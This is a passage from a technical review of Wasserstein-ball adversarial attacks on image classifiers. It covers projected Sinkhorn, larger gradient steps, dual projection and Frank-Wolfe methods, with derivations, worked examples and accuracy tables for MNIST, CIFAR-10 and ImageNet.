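The pixel from the earlier example had wⱼ = 0.5, sⱼ = 0.3 and λ = 10, and its projected value was 0.458. With a limit of r = 0.4, the first step gives βⱼ = log(0.4/0.3), about 0.288, and the second gives φⱼ = 1 − 0.288 = 0.712. This is positive, so the pixel stays at the limit. Substituting into the formula for zⱼ gives 0.5 − (0.288 + 0.712)/10 = 0.4, which matches the limit.

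This derivation is a better guide for implementing the method than the paper's pseudocode, which checks whether φ is negative right after setting its negative values to zero.

Hu and colleagues also changed the stopping rule. The 2019 program stopped when the dual value had almost stopped changing, which doesn't directly check whether the image is in the ball. The new program measures two errors: the plan's transport cost minus ε, and the difference between the projected image's total mass and 1. In an attack, the rounds continue until the first error is below 1% of ε and the second is below 0.01. For training, where a small violation does little harm, Hu and colleagues relaxed both thresholds to 0.1 to save time.

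The constraint more than doubled the running time, because the iteration needed more rounds to converge. Warm starts, in which each projection begins from the dual variables of the previous PGD step, recovered nearly all of this. The times below are for attacking a standard network on the 10,000 MNIST test images with one Tesla P100:

| Attack | Running time | Mean radius needed to fool the network |
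|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, 2019 | 34 minutes | 0.443 |
| With the brightness limit | 78 minutes | 0.460 |
| With the limit and warm starts | 38 minutes | 0.460 |
| With the limit, warm starts and a stronger gradient step | 38 minutes | 0.135 |

The limit raised the mean radius by only 4%, which fits the observation that the 2019 attack rarely left the ball. The big change is in the last row, and it added no running time.

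### Larger steps along the gradient itself

The stronger attack differs from the 2019 one in the size and direction of each PGD step. Wong and colleagues changed every pixel by 0.1 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. Hu and colleagues changed the most strongly affected pixel by 6% of the image's total mass. For an MNIST digit with a total mass of about 100, that is a change of 6 on the same scale, about 60 times as large. Such a step pushes the image far out of range, and the projection has to bring it back. For radii below about 0.12, Hu and colleagues shortened the step to ε/2, since a longer one slowed the Sinkhorn rounds without strengthening the attack.

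Hu and colleagues used the gradient itself rather than its signs, so the pixels that matter most to the classifier change the most. They chose it because sign steps were already known to give weaker attacks in ℓp balls. The difference is probably greater in a Wasserstein ball. Whereas each pixel in an ℓ∞ ball has its own limit, all pixels in a Wasserstein ball share one budget, so changing an unimportant pixel leaves less for the others.

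To separate the two effects, Hu and colleagues attacked the adversarially trained networks of 2019 with each version. They give the radius multiplied by the number of pixels in an image. On MNIST, with 784 pixels, a value of 100 means ε = 0.13. On CIFAR-10 it means about 0.1 if the count is the 1,024 pixel positions, or 0.03 if it is the 3,072 colour values. The table shows the accuracy that remains:

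| Network and attack | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2019 attack | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% | 83% | 71% |
| MNIST, larger step | 96% | 94% | 88% | 69% | 12% | 0% |
| MNIST, larger step along the gradient | 90% | 68% | 39% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10, 2019 attack | 82% | 82% | 82% | 81% | 80% | 77% |
| CIFAR-10, larger step | 80% | 70% | 55% | 23% | 1% | 0% |
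| CIFAR-10, larger step along the gradient | 68% | 35% | 20% | 9% | 1% | 0% |

At a value of 100, the full attack lowers accuracy from 94% to 39% on MNIST and from 82% to 20% on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, nearly all of that drop comes from the direction of the step. At 500, the larger step alone accounts for most of the drop. With a large budget, the small sign steps of 2019 apparently never got far from the centre of the ball, because the entropy term kept pulling the image back towards it.

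Hu and colleagues reduced both networks' accuracy almost to zero, even though they kept the entropy term and the approximate projection. The robustness reported in 2019 was therefore mostly due to a weak attack.

### Training against the stronger attack

Hu and colleagues then trained new networks on images from their own attack, for 100 epochs on MNIST and 200 on CIFAR-10. For each image, the radius grew exponentially from 0.1 towards 10. The upper part of that range may have had no effect, because no plan could have a transport cost above 2.83 if the attack used the 5 × 5 window from 2019.

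The new networks reached 81% accuracy on MNIST and 52% on CIFAR-10 against the new attack at a value of 100, compared with 39% and 20% for the 2019 networks. Their accuracy on unaltered images was 92.8% on MNIST, about 4 points below the 2019 robust network, and 84.4% on CIFAR-10, about 3 points above it.

At large radii, the new networks were slightly less accurate against the older attack than the 2019 ones. Hu and colleagues suggest that the 2019 networks had overfitted to the weak attack, much as networks trained on single-step ℓ∞ attacks can learn to resist only those attacks. They also considered whether the new networks were too small for a harder task. The workshop version of the paper, *Improved Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2020), adds that doubling the layer width did not meaningfully reduce the gap.

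They tested the new networks with four step sizes, including one larger than the 0.06 used in training:

| Dataset | Step size | Running time | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.02 | 1.8 hours | 84% | 72% | 49% | 21% | 2% |
| MNIST | 0.04 | 2.1 hours | 81% | 68% | 42% | 15% | 1% |
| MNIST | 0.06 | 2.5 hours | 81% | 67% | 41% | 14% | 1% |
| MNIST | 0.08 | 3.0 hours | 81% | 67% | 41% | 14% | 1% |
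| CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 3.7 hours | 52% | 44% | 44% | 44% | 44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.04 | 4.6 hours | 52% | 43% | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.06 | 4.9 hours | 52% | 43% | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.08 | 5.0 hours | 51% | 42% | 42% | 42% | 42% |

Increasing the step size beyond 0.04 takes more time and gains almost nothing. Above 0.08, the Sinkhorn rounds failed numerically. A robust network also takes longer to evaluate, because fewer images drop out early. According to Hu and colleagues' code page, attacking the retrained MNIST network took 2.5 hours at the standard step size, compared with about 27 minutes for the 2019 robust network.

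The CIFAR-10 figures look suspicious because accuracy stays at 43% as the attacker's budget grows from 200 to 1,600, even though a larger budget should fool more images. The same attack reduced the 2019 network's accuracy to zero. Most likely, the attack gets stuck on these images, perhaps because the gradient no longer points in a useful direction, and the network is less robust than 43% suggests. Later evidence supports this. In *Sinkhorn Adversarial Attack and Defense*, Subramanyam used a different kind of attack to reduce the retrained networks' accuracy to 4.66% on MNIST and 0% on CIFAR-10, although the radii are not comparable.

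### Shifts, rotations and blurs

Wong and colleagues had proposed the Wasserstein ball because shifts, rotations and blurs move brightness to nearby pixels. If the idea is right, a network that resists Wasserstein attacks should also cope better with these changes. Hu and colleagues put this to the test by applying fixed versions of each change to the test images. The "trained" columns are for the networks trained against their attack:

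| Change to the image | MNIST, standard | MNIST, trained | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9 | 92.8 | 94.8 | 84.4 |
| Shift, 5% | 97.8 | 91.2 | 94.5 | 84.0 |
| Shift, 10% | 85.8 | 82.3 | 94.5 | 84.0 |
| Shift, 20% | 48.3 | 49.3 | 93.6 | 81.7 |
| Rotation, 5° | 98.5 | 91.0 | 91.6 | 82.8 |
| Rotation, 10° | 97.7 | 88.7 | 86.6 | 81.3 |
| Rotation, 20° | 91.9 | 79.1 | 64.1 | 70.6 |
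| Blur, width 3 | 98.6 | 88.0 | 35.1 | 69.5 |
| Blur, width 5 | 93.1 | 75.1 | 17.8 | 35.1 |
| Blur, width 7 | 62.4 | 58.4 | 15.4 | 24.7 |

All figures are percentages of correctly classified images. Shifts are fractions of the image width, and the blur is a Gaussian filter whose width is given in pixels.

Training clearly helps only against blur on CIFAR-10, where it raises accuracy with the narrowest filter from 35.1% to 69.5%. The trained network also does 6.5 points better on CIFAR-10 images rotated by 20 degrees, and one point better on the largest MNIST shift. In every other case the standard network is more accurate, often by about the same margin as on unaltered images. On MNIST, its lead grows for rotations and for the two narrower blurs. A 20-degree rotation lowers the standard network's accuracy by 7 points and the trained network's by nearly 14.

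Wasserstein distance does not explain the pattern. On CIFAR-10, the narrowest blur and a rotation of 5 degrees both lie at an average distance of 0.8, yet training gained 34 points on the blur and lost 9 on the rotation. One difference is that the standard network already handled the small rotation well, which left little to gain. The attack may also contribute, because its regularised projection spreads each pixel's mass over its neighbours, so the training images were probably already a little blurred.

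Fixed changes are also a milder test than the grid search by Engstrom and colleagues, which kept the worst combination for each image. That is why a standard CIFAR-10 network can score 93.6% here on shifts of a fifth of the image, while theirs fell to 3% under the grid search.

Studies of ℓp training disagree on the same question. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) found that ℓ2 adversarial training with a tiny radius helped against every type of corruption it tested, including noise and weather effects. *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness* (2020) found that adversarial training made networks perform worse on natural perturbations. The size of the training radius may account for part of the disagreement. Hu and colleagues trained with very large radii and lost 6 to 10 points of accuracy on unaltered images, but they did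 not report results for a small radius.

### Two explanations and a smoothness constraint

Hu and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor result. One is that the defence is still too weak. A 5% shift moves an MNIST digit by a Wasserstein distance of about 1.0, and at that radius the trained network withstood their attack on only 14% of the images. Better training methods might extend the protection to real shifts.

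The other is that the Wasserstein ball includes not only shifts and blurs but also an enormous number of irregular rearrangements that no camera would produce, and a network has limited capacity to resist them all. Hu and colleagues describe a spectrum from narrow families of changes, such as rotations, to broad ones like the Wasserstein ball. Broad families are harder to defend against but require no guess about which changes will occur. For rotations, Hu and colleagues consider it effective to add rotated copies to the training data, but Engstrom and colleagues found that such augmentation gave only "relatively small robustness" against the worst rotation and shift.

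A threat model between these extremes could admit only smooth movements, in which neighbouring pixels send their mass in similar directions. Hu and colleagues suggest limiting the variance of the transport plan:

Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ ‖j − i‖² − ‖ Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ (j − i) ‖²,

where i and j stand for pixel positions. If every unit of mass makes the same move, the variance is zero. In the row of six pixels from the first section, the one-pixel shift therefore has variance 0. Greying the row moves half the mass by three pixels and leaves the other half in place, which gives 4.5 − 2.25 = 2.25.

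This constraint isn't convex. A shift of the whole image one pixel to the left has variance 0, as does a shift one pixel to the right, but the average of the two plans sends half the mass each way and has variance 1. An average of permitted plans may therefore not be permitted, and the Sinkhorn approach, which relies on a concave dual problem, is no longer guaranteed to find the nearest point.

The variance also penalises some smooth changes. When an image rotates about its centre, opposite sides move in opposite directions, so the average movement is near zero and the variance is large. Comparing each pixel's movement only with that of its neighbours would avoid this. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (2018) described an attack that moved pixels along a flow field and penalised differences between the movements of adjacent pixels. The attack had no Wasserstein budget, so it did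 not need a projection onto a ball.

Hu and colleagues also mention a simpler option: smoothing the gradient with a Gaussian filter before each PGD step and leaving the ball as it is. They tried neither idea. With either one, the 5 × 5 window would still limit shifts to two pixels.

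## Exact projection and the Frank-Wolfe method, 2020

Hu and colleagues strengthened the attack by changing the gradient step, but they still projected with an entropy term. Later in 2020, Kaiwen Wu, Allen Wang and Yaoliang Yu at the University of Waterloo replaced that projection. They developed two attacks that search over transport plans instead of images, one that projects exactly and one that needs no projection.

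### How far projected Sinkhorn falls short

Wu and colleagues had tested projected Sinkhorn on two random images with a ball of radius 0.5. They also tried a ball of radius 1.0, which already contains the image, so an exact projection leaves it where it is. The table shows both sets of results:

| γ | Distance, radius 0.5 | Rounds | Distance, radius 1.0 | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.267 | 28 | 0.356 | 21 |
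| 0.0002 | 0.402 | 44 | 0.498 | 111 |
| 0.0001 | 0.437 | 205 | 0.555 | 197 |
| 0.00005 | failed numerically | – | failed numerically | – |
| Exact | 0.500 | – | 0.797 | – |

The error is larger for the bigger ball, which already contained the image, so the projection should have left it unchanged. With γ = 0.001, the projection moved the image more than halfway to the centre. Even with the weakest entropy term that ran, it reduced the distance to the centre by 30%.

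The cause is the imbalance that Wu illustrated with a uniform image. When w is close to x, the best plan leaves nearly all the mass in place. But such a plan has almost the lowest entropy possible for its row totals, so the entropy term pushes the solution towards spreading the mass, and the squared-distance term is too small to offset much of that effect.

By a rough calculation, half the squared distance between two of the random images is about 0.0008. Within a budget of 1.0, spreading every pixel's mass over its 5 × 5 window can raise the plan's entropy by about 2.6. With γ = 0.001, this changes the entropy term by 0.0026, about three times the entire squared-distance term. With γ = 0.0001, the change is 0.00026, still a third of the squared-distance term.

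If a gradient step carries w far outside the ball, the squared distance is large and outweighs the entropy term. Wu and colleagues believe this is why large steps strengthen an attack that uses projected Sinkhorn. The step sizes from the earlier papers fit this explanation. Changing every pixel of an MNIST digit by 0.1, as Wong and colleagues did, makes half the squared distance about 0.0004 after normalisation. Hu and colleagues changed one pixel by 6% of the total mass, which alone contributes 0.0018 to the same quantity. However, large steps also make PGD unstable, so it may not settle on a good solution.

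### Searching over plans instead of images

The Wasserstein ball is hard to search because even checking whether an image belongs to it requires solving a large linear program, as Wu points out. A transport plan is easy to check because we only need to confirm that its rows add up to the original image, its entries are nonnegative, and its total transport cost is within the budget.

So the attack can choose the plan and let the plan determine the image. The attacked image z is the list of column totals, zⱼ = Σᵢ Πᵢⱼ. Substituting this into the loss gives

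maximise L(θ, z(Π), y) over Π ≥ 0,

subject to Σⱼ Πᵢⱼ = xᵢ for every i, and Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ ≤ εM.

Here M is the total mass of the original image, which Wu and colleagues do not scale to 1. The column condition is gone because any column totals are acceptable. The upper limit on pixel values is also gone, and the attack has to handle it later.

The new problem has the same solutions as the old one and amounts to placing a fixed linear layer, which sums the columns of Π, in front of the classifier. The gradient is no harder to compute. Mass that arrives at pixel j has the same effect on the loss wherever it came from, so the derivative with respect to Πᵢⱼ equals the derivative with respect to zⱼ. One backward pass through the network gives all n of these derivatives, and they make up every row of the gradient matrix.

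### Projection with a single multiplier

PGD on plans takes a gradient step from Π to a table G, which usually breaks the conditions, and then looks for the nearest allowed plan:

minimise ½ Σᵢⱼ (Πᵢⱼ − Gᵢⱼ)²,

subject to the conditions above. This is a quadratic program with up to n² unknowns, and general-purpose solvers are too slow for it. The method of Wu and colleagues, called dual projection, attaches a multiplier to only one condition, the limit on the transport cost. This is the budget multiplier ψ. The row conditions stay as they are.

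For a fixed ψ, the quantity to minimise for each entry is ½(Πᵢⱼ − Gᵢⱼ)² + ψΠᵢⱼCᵢⱼ. Completing the square turns it into

½(Πᵢⱼ − (Gᵢⱼ − ψCᵢⱼ))²

plus terms that do not depend on Π. The task is now to find the plan nearest to the table G − ψC whose rows have the right totals. No remaining condition links one row to another, so the computer can solve all the rows separately and in parallel.

The set of nonnegative lists with a fixed total is called a simplex, and projecting onto it is a standard operation. The projection subtracts the same number τ from every entry of the row and replaces negative results with zero. After sorting the row, the computer can find the τ that makes the remaining entries add up to xᵢ. Sorting n entries takes on the order of n log n operations, so a full plan takes n² log n. With a k × k window, this falls to nk² log k.

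It remains to find ψ. Maximising the dual function g(ψ) does this, and its slope is

g′(ψ) = Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ(ψ) Cᵢⱼ − εM,

the cost of the current plan minus the budget. If the plan costs too much, ψ has to rise. If it costs less than the budget, ψ has to fall, unless it is already zero. Since g is concave, the sign of the slope always points towards the solution, and bisection can find it:

1. Start with an interval that contains the right ψ.
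2. Try the midpoint, and project all the rows for that ψ.
3. If the plan costs more than the budget, keep the upper half of the interval. Otherwise keep the lower half.
4. Repeat until the interval is short enough.

The lower end of the first interval is 0. For the upper end, Wu and colleagues proved that the right ψ is never larger than

(2 max |Gᵢⱼ| + max xᵢ) / (the smallest cost between two different pixels).

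When ψ is above this value, the diagonal entry of each row in G − ψC exceeds every other entry by more than the row's total mass. The simplex projection then leaves all the mass in place, so the plan has zero transport cost and ψ must be too high.

Each round halves the interval, so ten rounds add about three decimal digits of precision. Wu and colleagues stopped when the interval was shorter than 0.0001 or the transport cost was within 0.0001 of the budget. They also divided the gradient by its largest entry, which usually kept the upper bound between 2 and 3. Halving an interval of that length 15 times brings it below 0.0001, so the search often ended after exactly 15 rounds. They recommend computing the final plan from the upper end of the last interval, because that plan's transport cost never exceeds the budget.

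### A bisection by hand

As an example, let x = (0.5, 0.5, 0) be a row of three pixels with a total mass of 1, and let the budget be 0.3. Suppose only the brightness of the third pixel affects the loss, so the gradient is (0, 0, 1). The attack starts with the plan that leaves all mass in place and takes a step of size 0.5, which adds 0.5 to every entry in the third column. The first two rows of G are then (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 0.5, 0.5). The third pixel is black and has no mass to send, so its row stays empty.

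The upper bound on ψ is 2 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5, so the first trial value is 0.75.

| Trial ψ | Mass from pixel 1 to 3 | Mass from pixel 2 to 3 | Transport cost | Next interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.7500 |
| 0.3750 | 0 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0 to 0.3750 |
| 0.1875 | 0.063 | 0.156 | 0.281 | 0 to 0.1875 |
| 0.0938 | 0.156 | 0.203 | 0.516 | 0.0938 to 0.1875 |
| 0.1406 | 0.109 | 0.180 | 0.398 | 0.1406 to 0.1875 |
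| 0.1641 | 0.086 | 0.168 | 0.340 | 0.1641 to 0.1875 |
| Limit: 0.1800 | 0.070 | 0.160 | 0.300 | – |

The last line is easy to check. The transport cost from pixel 1 to pixel 3 is 2 per unit of mass, so the first row of G − ψC is (0.5, −0.18, 0.14). Subtracting τ = 0.07 and setting the negative entry to zero gives (0.43, 0, 0.07), which adds up to 0.5. The second row is (−0.18, 0.5, 0.32), and the same steps with τ = 0.16 give (0, 0.34, 0.16). The column totals are the attacked image, (0.43, 0.34, 0.23).

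This projection is exact, but it finds the nearest plan, which may not produce the nearest image. The same gradient step on the image itself would have reached w = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The nearest image to w in the Wasserstein ball is (0.433, 0.333, 0.233), slightly different from the result above. The difference hardly matters for an attack, because both images are in the ball and PGD requires only a consistent notion of distance in the space it searches. PGD with dual projection would reach the global maximum if the loss were concave, but for a neural network it can only reach a point where no small allowed change raises the loss.

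An image-space projection is still possible, but it takes many steps. In the test with random images, Wu and colleagues ran PGD on transport plans to minimise the squared distance between the column totals and the target image. After enough steps, PGD reached distances of 0.500 and 0.797, correct to three decimal places.

### Dykstra's algorithm

Before they developed dual projection, Wu and colleagues tried an older method. The allowed plans are those that belong to two simpler sets: plans with the right rows, and tables whose transport cost is within the budget. Projecting onto the first set takes one simplex projection per row. Projecting onto the second takes a single formula, which subtracts a multiple of C from the table:

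Π − C · max(Σᵢⱼ ΠᵢⱼCᵢⱼ − εM, 0) / Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ².

Projecting onto the two sets in turn leads to a plan in both, but not necessarily the nearest one. Dykstra's algorithm, from the 1980s, corrects this by storing how each projection moved the point and undoing that movement before projecting onto the same set again. The points then converge to the true projection.

The algorithm was slow. On a random 10 × 10 image, whose plan has 10,000 entries, Wu found that it took a few hundred iterations before the error began to shrink at a steady rate, and even then the error shrank slowly. Each iteration projects every row onto a simplex, as each round of bisection does, so an attack would have had to do many times more work at every PGD step than with bisection.

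Dykstra's algorithm can also stop making visible progress. Bauschke, Burachik and colleagues (2020), in *On Dykstra's algorithm*, showed that it can stall for an arbitrarily long time on a line and a square. Vestini and Kempf (2025), in *Fast-Forwarding Stalling in Dykstra's Algorithm*, derived a formula for the length of a stall when the sets have flat faces, as they do here, and used it to skip the stall in one update. This saved 14 cycles in their example with a box and a line. It would probably not have fixed the Wasserstein attack, because the errors that Wu plotted fell gradually rather than stalling, and skipping stalls does not speed up slow convergence.

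### Frank-Wolfe steps

The second attack avoids projection by never leaving the allowed set. It uses a method that Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published in 1956 for quadratic programs. At each step, the method replaces the loss with a linear approximation, finds the allowed point that maximises this approximation, and moves part of the way towards it. For transport plans, the steps are:

1. Compute the table H, with Hᵢⱼ = −∂L/∂zⱼ.
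2. Find the allowed plan Π̂ that minimises Σᵢⱼ Π̂ᵢⱼ Hᵢⱼ.
3. Replace Π with (1 − η)Π + ηΠ̂, where η lies between 0 and 1.

Both Π and Π̂ have the right row totals and stay within the budget, so any weighted average of them does too. Wu and colleagues set η = 2/(t + 1) at step t, so the first step moves all the way to Π̂, the second moves two thirds of the way and the third moves halfway. This schedule needs no tuning, whereas they had to choose the step size for PGD by experiment.

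The linear problem tends to have extreme solutions. For the three pixels above, the solution brightens pixel 3 in the way that requires the least transport, using the whole budget to move 0.3 from pixel 2. The result is (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). A PGD step of size 0.5 raised pixel 3 to only 0.23, though a larger step would also have reached 0.3. Averaging over later steps makes the result less extreme when the gradient changes.

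Frank-Wolfe attacks already existed for ℓp balls. According to *Conditional Gradient Methods* (2022), the linear problem over an ℓp ball has a closed-form solution, while the projection can require a great deal of computation for values of p other than 1, 2 and infinity. The book also reports that Frank-Wolfe attacks tend to stay inside the ball, whereas PGD quickly reaches the boundary. Frank-Wolfe's smaller perturbations help an attacker who wants to change as little as possible, but in a robustness test at a fixed radius they use only part of the perturbation allowed.

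Later variants of Frank-Wolfe do not seem to offer attackers much. Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025), in *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks*, compared several of them in ℓ1 balls. With a radius of 64/255, ten plain Frank-Wolfe steps lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 from 94.4% to 92.1%. Adding momentum, which averages the gradient over several steps, gave the same result to one decimal place. PGD lowered accuracy only to 94.2%. The study did not cover Wasserstein balls, where the linear problem has no closed-form solution.

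### Why the linear step needs an entropy term

Wu and colleagues first tried to solve the linear problem in the same way as the projection, with one multiplier for the transport cost. For a fixed ψ, the mass at pixel i should go to whichever pixel j has the smallest value of Hᵢⱼ + ψCᵢⱼ. The dual function is

−ψεM + Σᵢ xᵢ minⱼ (Hᵢⱼ + ψCᵢⱼ).

Bisection easily finds the maximizing ψ, which is bounded above by 2 max |Hᵢⱼ| divided by the smallest transport cost. The attack also needs the corresponding transport plan, which is harder to recover.

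The paper's example has two pixels. All the mass starts at the first, so x = (1, 0). Moving one unit of mass to the second pixel costs 1, and the budget is 0.5. The first row of H is (1, −1), so each unit moved improves the objective by 2. The best plan moves 0.5 units, the most the budget allows.

The dual solution is ψ = 2. Leaving a unit in place then has the value 1, and moving it has the value −1 + 2 × 1 = 1, so the two options are tied. Moving nothing, moving half and moving everything all minimise the penalised objective, but moving nothing leaves the budget unused and moving everything uses twice the budget. If rounding error changes the computed values to 1 + ξ for staying and 1 − ξ for moving, with a tiny positive ξ, all the mass moves and the attacked image lies outside the ball.

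Ties like this are common. As ψ rises, the cost of the plan falls in jumps, because each pixel's mass changes destination all at once, and the budget nearly always lies between two levels. In the three-pixel example, the cost is 1.5 when ψ is below 0.5, then 0.5 until ψ reaches 1, and then zero, so no plan that follows the rule has a cost of exactly 0.3. In a photograph, a tie would usually involve only one pixel or a few, so the error would be much smaller than in this extreme case.

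The plan must use the whole budget whenever ψ is positive, and one option is to solve for the tied entries from this condition. This is enough in the two-pixel example, but in general it requires solving a system of equations, which is poorly suited to a GPU. Another option would be to keep the plans from the two ends of the last bisection interval and average them in the proportion that meets the budget, which is half of each in the two-pixel example.

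Wu and colleagues chose to add a small entropy term instead:

minimise Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ Hᵢⱼ + γ Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ log Πᵢⱼ.

Write αᵢ for the multiplier of row i. Setting the derivative with respect to Πᵢⱼ to zero gives

Hᵢⱼ + ψCᵢⱼ + γ(log Πᵢⱼ + 1) − αᵢ = 0.

Each entry is therefore proportional to exp(−(Hᵢⱼ + ψCᵢⱼ)/γ), and the row total determines the constant:

Πᵢⱼ = xᵢ · exp(−(Hᵢⱼ + ψCᵢⱼ)/γ) / Σₗ exp(−(Hᵢₗ + ψCᵢₗ)/γ),

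where l runs over all the destinations for pixel i. This formula is called a softmin. Most of the mass goes to the destination with the smallest value, and destinations that are nearly as good receive a share. There is exactly one plan for each ψ, and it changes smoothly. In the two-pixel example, the share that moves is 1/(1 + exp((ψ − 2)/γ)). With γ = 0.001 it falls from 73% at ψ = 1.999 to 27% at ψ = 2.001, and at ψ = 2 it is exactly half.

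The bisection works as before, with the softmin in place of the simplex projections. Since it needs no sorting, a round takes on the order of n² operations for a full plan, or nk² with a window. The upper bound becomes

(2 max |Hᵢⱼ| + γ log(Σᵢⱼ xᵢCᵢⱼ / (εM))) / (the smallest cost),

or zero if the numerator is negative. With γ = 0.001, a 5 × 5 window and a radius of 0.005, the extra term is only about 0.009. Wu and colleagues also tried Newton's method, which can be faster than bisection, but it sometimes failed to converge. The smoothed dual function still has nearly straight pieces joined by sharp bends, and a Newton step can easily overshoot a bend.

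### Why entropy does less harm here

The Frank-Wolfe attack, like projected Sinkhorn, solves its subproblem approximately, but the entropy term harms its results far less. In the test with random images, Frank-Wolfe reached 0.500 and 0.797 with γ = 0.001, while projected Sinkhorn reached 0.267 and 0.356 with the same γ.

Projected Sinkhorn balances the entropy term against a squared distance, which was about 0.0008 for the random images. The Frank-Wolfe attack instead uses gradient values, scaled so that the largest entry is 1. This scaling does not change the solution of the original linear problem, but it puts γ on the same scale for every image. Wu and colleagues could therefore use γ = 0.001 on all three datasets, whereas projected Sinkhorn needs a smaller γ for larger images.

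The number of bisection rounds hardly depends on γ either, because each round halves the interval whatever γ is. Sinkhorn iterations, by contrast, slow down as γ gets smaller.

Weed (2018), in *An explicit analysis of the entropic penalty in linear programming*, proved that the error shrinks exponentially in 1/γ once γ is small enough. This threshold depends on the gap between the best solution and the next best. For one pixel with 25 possible destinations and a fixed ψ, the exponential decrease begins when the best destination leads the next best by about 4.2γ, or 0.0042 with γ = 0.001.

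Under the softmin formula, if the best destination leads the other 24 by 0.01, only 0.1% of the mass goes elsewhere. If it leads by 0.001, about 90% goes elsewhere, but each misplaced unit is then only 0.001 worse. For a whole image, a single plan almost as good as the best can make the gap extremely small, so Weed's exponential bound may be uninformative for a particular attack. His slower bound, under which the error is at most proportional to γ, always applies.

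Wu and colleagues released both routines in a code repository, *fast wasserstein adversarial*, and suggested that they could be useful for other problems with a Wasserstein constraint. Both routines require only that the transport cost be zero for mass that stays in place and positive for mass that moves.

### Correcting the pixel range at the end

Neither attack limits how much mass a pixel can receive. Wu and colleagues measured the effect on the first 100 MNIST test images, with a radius of 0.5. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from the original, the highest pixel value in any image, and the largest share of an image's mass that exceeded the limit of 1:

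| Attack | Average distance | Highest pixel value | Mass above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected Sinkhorn, γ = 0.001 | 0.110 | 1.47 | 3.6% |
| PGD with dual projection | 0.493 | 4.12 | 15.8% |
| PGD with dual projection, corrected | 0.445 | 1.00 | 0.0% |
| Frank-Wolfe | 0.428 | 3.96 | 10.4% |
| Frank-Wolfe, corrected | 0.399 | 1.00 | 0.0% |

PGD with dual projection used almost the entire radius, while projected Sinkhorn used about a fifth. But it made some pixels four times as bright as white. Clipping those pixels would destroy mass, as Hu and colleagues had found, so the correction has to move the excess to other pixels.

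One more projection adds the condition Σᵢ Πᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for every pixel j. Each condition has its own multiplier μⱼ ≥ 0, which limits the mass delivered to pixel j. When ψ and all the μⱼ are fixed, the rows are independent again, so the computer projects each row of the table with entries Gᵢⱼ − ψCᵢⱼ − μⱼ onto its simplex separately, where G is now the attack's final plan.

The search for the multipliers makes this slow. The correction has n + 1 unknowns, too many for bisection alone, and raising the charge at one pixel pushes mass towards others, which may then receive more than 1. Wu therefore alternates between two stages. The first holds the charges fixed and finds ψ by bisection. The second holds ψ fixed and takes 10 to 20 accelerated gradient steps on the charges, raising μⱼ where a pixel receives more than 1 and lowering it where a pixel receives less. A few hundred alternations make the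 pixel values accurate to about three decimal places.

If each alternation includes about 15 rounds of bisection, 300 alternations need between 7,500 and 10,500 projections of the whole table, while a plain dual projection needs only 15. One correction therefore takes as much work as 500 to 700 plain dual projections, and Wu and colleagues recommend running it only once, after the attack has finished.

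Leaving the correction to the end weakens the attack. Suppose the third pixel in the earlier example could hold only 0.2 instead of the 0.23 it received. The nearest plan that respects this limit produces the image (0.445, 0.355, 0.2), whose Wasserstein distance from the original is 0.255, below the budget of 0.3. The plan also wastes some transport, because pixels 1 and 2 now send 0.0075 of mass to each other. The correction selects the nearest plan regardless of the loss. An attacker who respected the limit at every step could use the remaining budget on other pixels.

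Hu and colleagues did enforce the limit at every step. Their Sinkhorn method already had a multiplier for each column, so the limit only added a second case to the column step. Dual projection is fast because it uses no column multipliers, but without them it can't enforce a limit on the columns efficiently. Wu expected other added constraints to cause similar difficulties.

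## What the stronger attacks showed on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Wu and colleagues compared their two attacks with projected Sinkhorn on three datasets. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they attacked the standard networks that Wong and colleagues had used in 2019. For ImageNet, they attacked a downloaded ResNet-50, a residual network with 50 layers, on the first 100 validation images. Every attack used straight-line distance as the transport cost and moved mass only within a 5 × 5 window.

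### Accuracy under the three attacks

The table gives the percentage of images that each network still classified correctly. The row for projected Sinkhorn uses the weakest entropy term that ran without numerical failure. "Uncorrected" means Wu and colleagues skipped the final step that brings pixel values back below 1.

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.1 | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.001 | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.005 | ImageNet, ε = 0.001 | ImageNet, ε = 0.005 |
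|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9 | 98.9 | 94.8 | 94.8 | 72 | 72 |
| Projected Sinkhorn | 95.2 | 58.2 | 89.9 | 65.6 | 61.2 | 38.1 |
| PGD with dual projection | 63.4 | 1.4 | 30.3 | 3.4 | 9 | 7 |
| Frank-Wolfe | 67.5 | 2.2 | 33.5 | 3.7 | 10 | 7 |
| Dual projection, uncorrected | 42.6 | 0.4 | 25.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Frank-Wolfe, uncorrected | 48.3 | 1.0 | 29.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |

On CIFAR-10, dual projection reduced accuracy to 3.4% at a radius of 0.005, which lets the attacker move half a percent of an image's mass by one pixel. In 2019, projected Sinkhorn had needed a radius twenty times as large, 0.1, to reduce the same network's accuracy to 3%.

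Dual projection was usually a little stronger than Frank-Wolfe. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because its projection is exact and because they had tuned its step size, whereas Frank-Wolfe ran on its default schedule. Projection isn't always stronger, though, since plain Frank-Wolfe lowered accuracy more than PGD did in the ℓ1 balls that Korotkova and Katrutsa tested in 2025.

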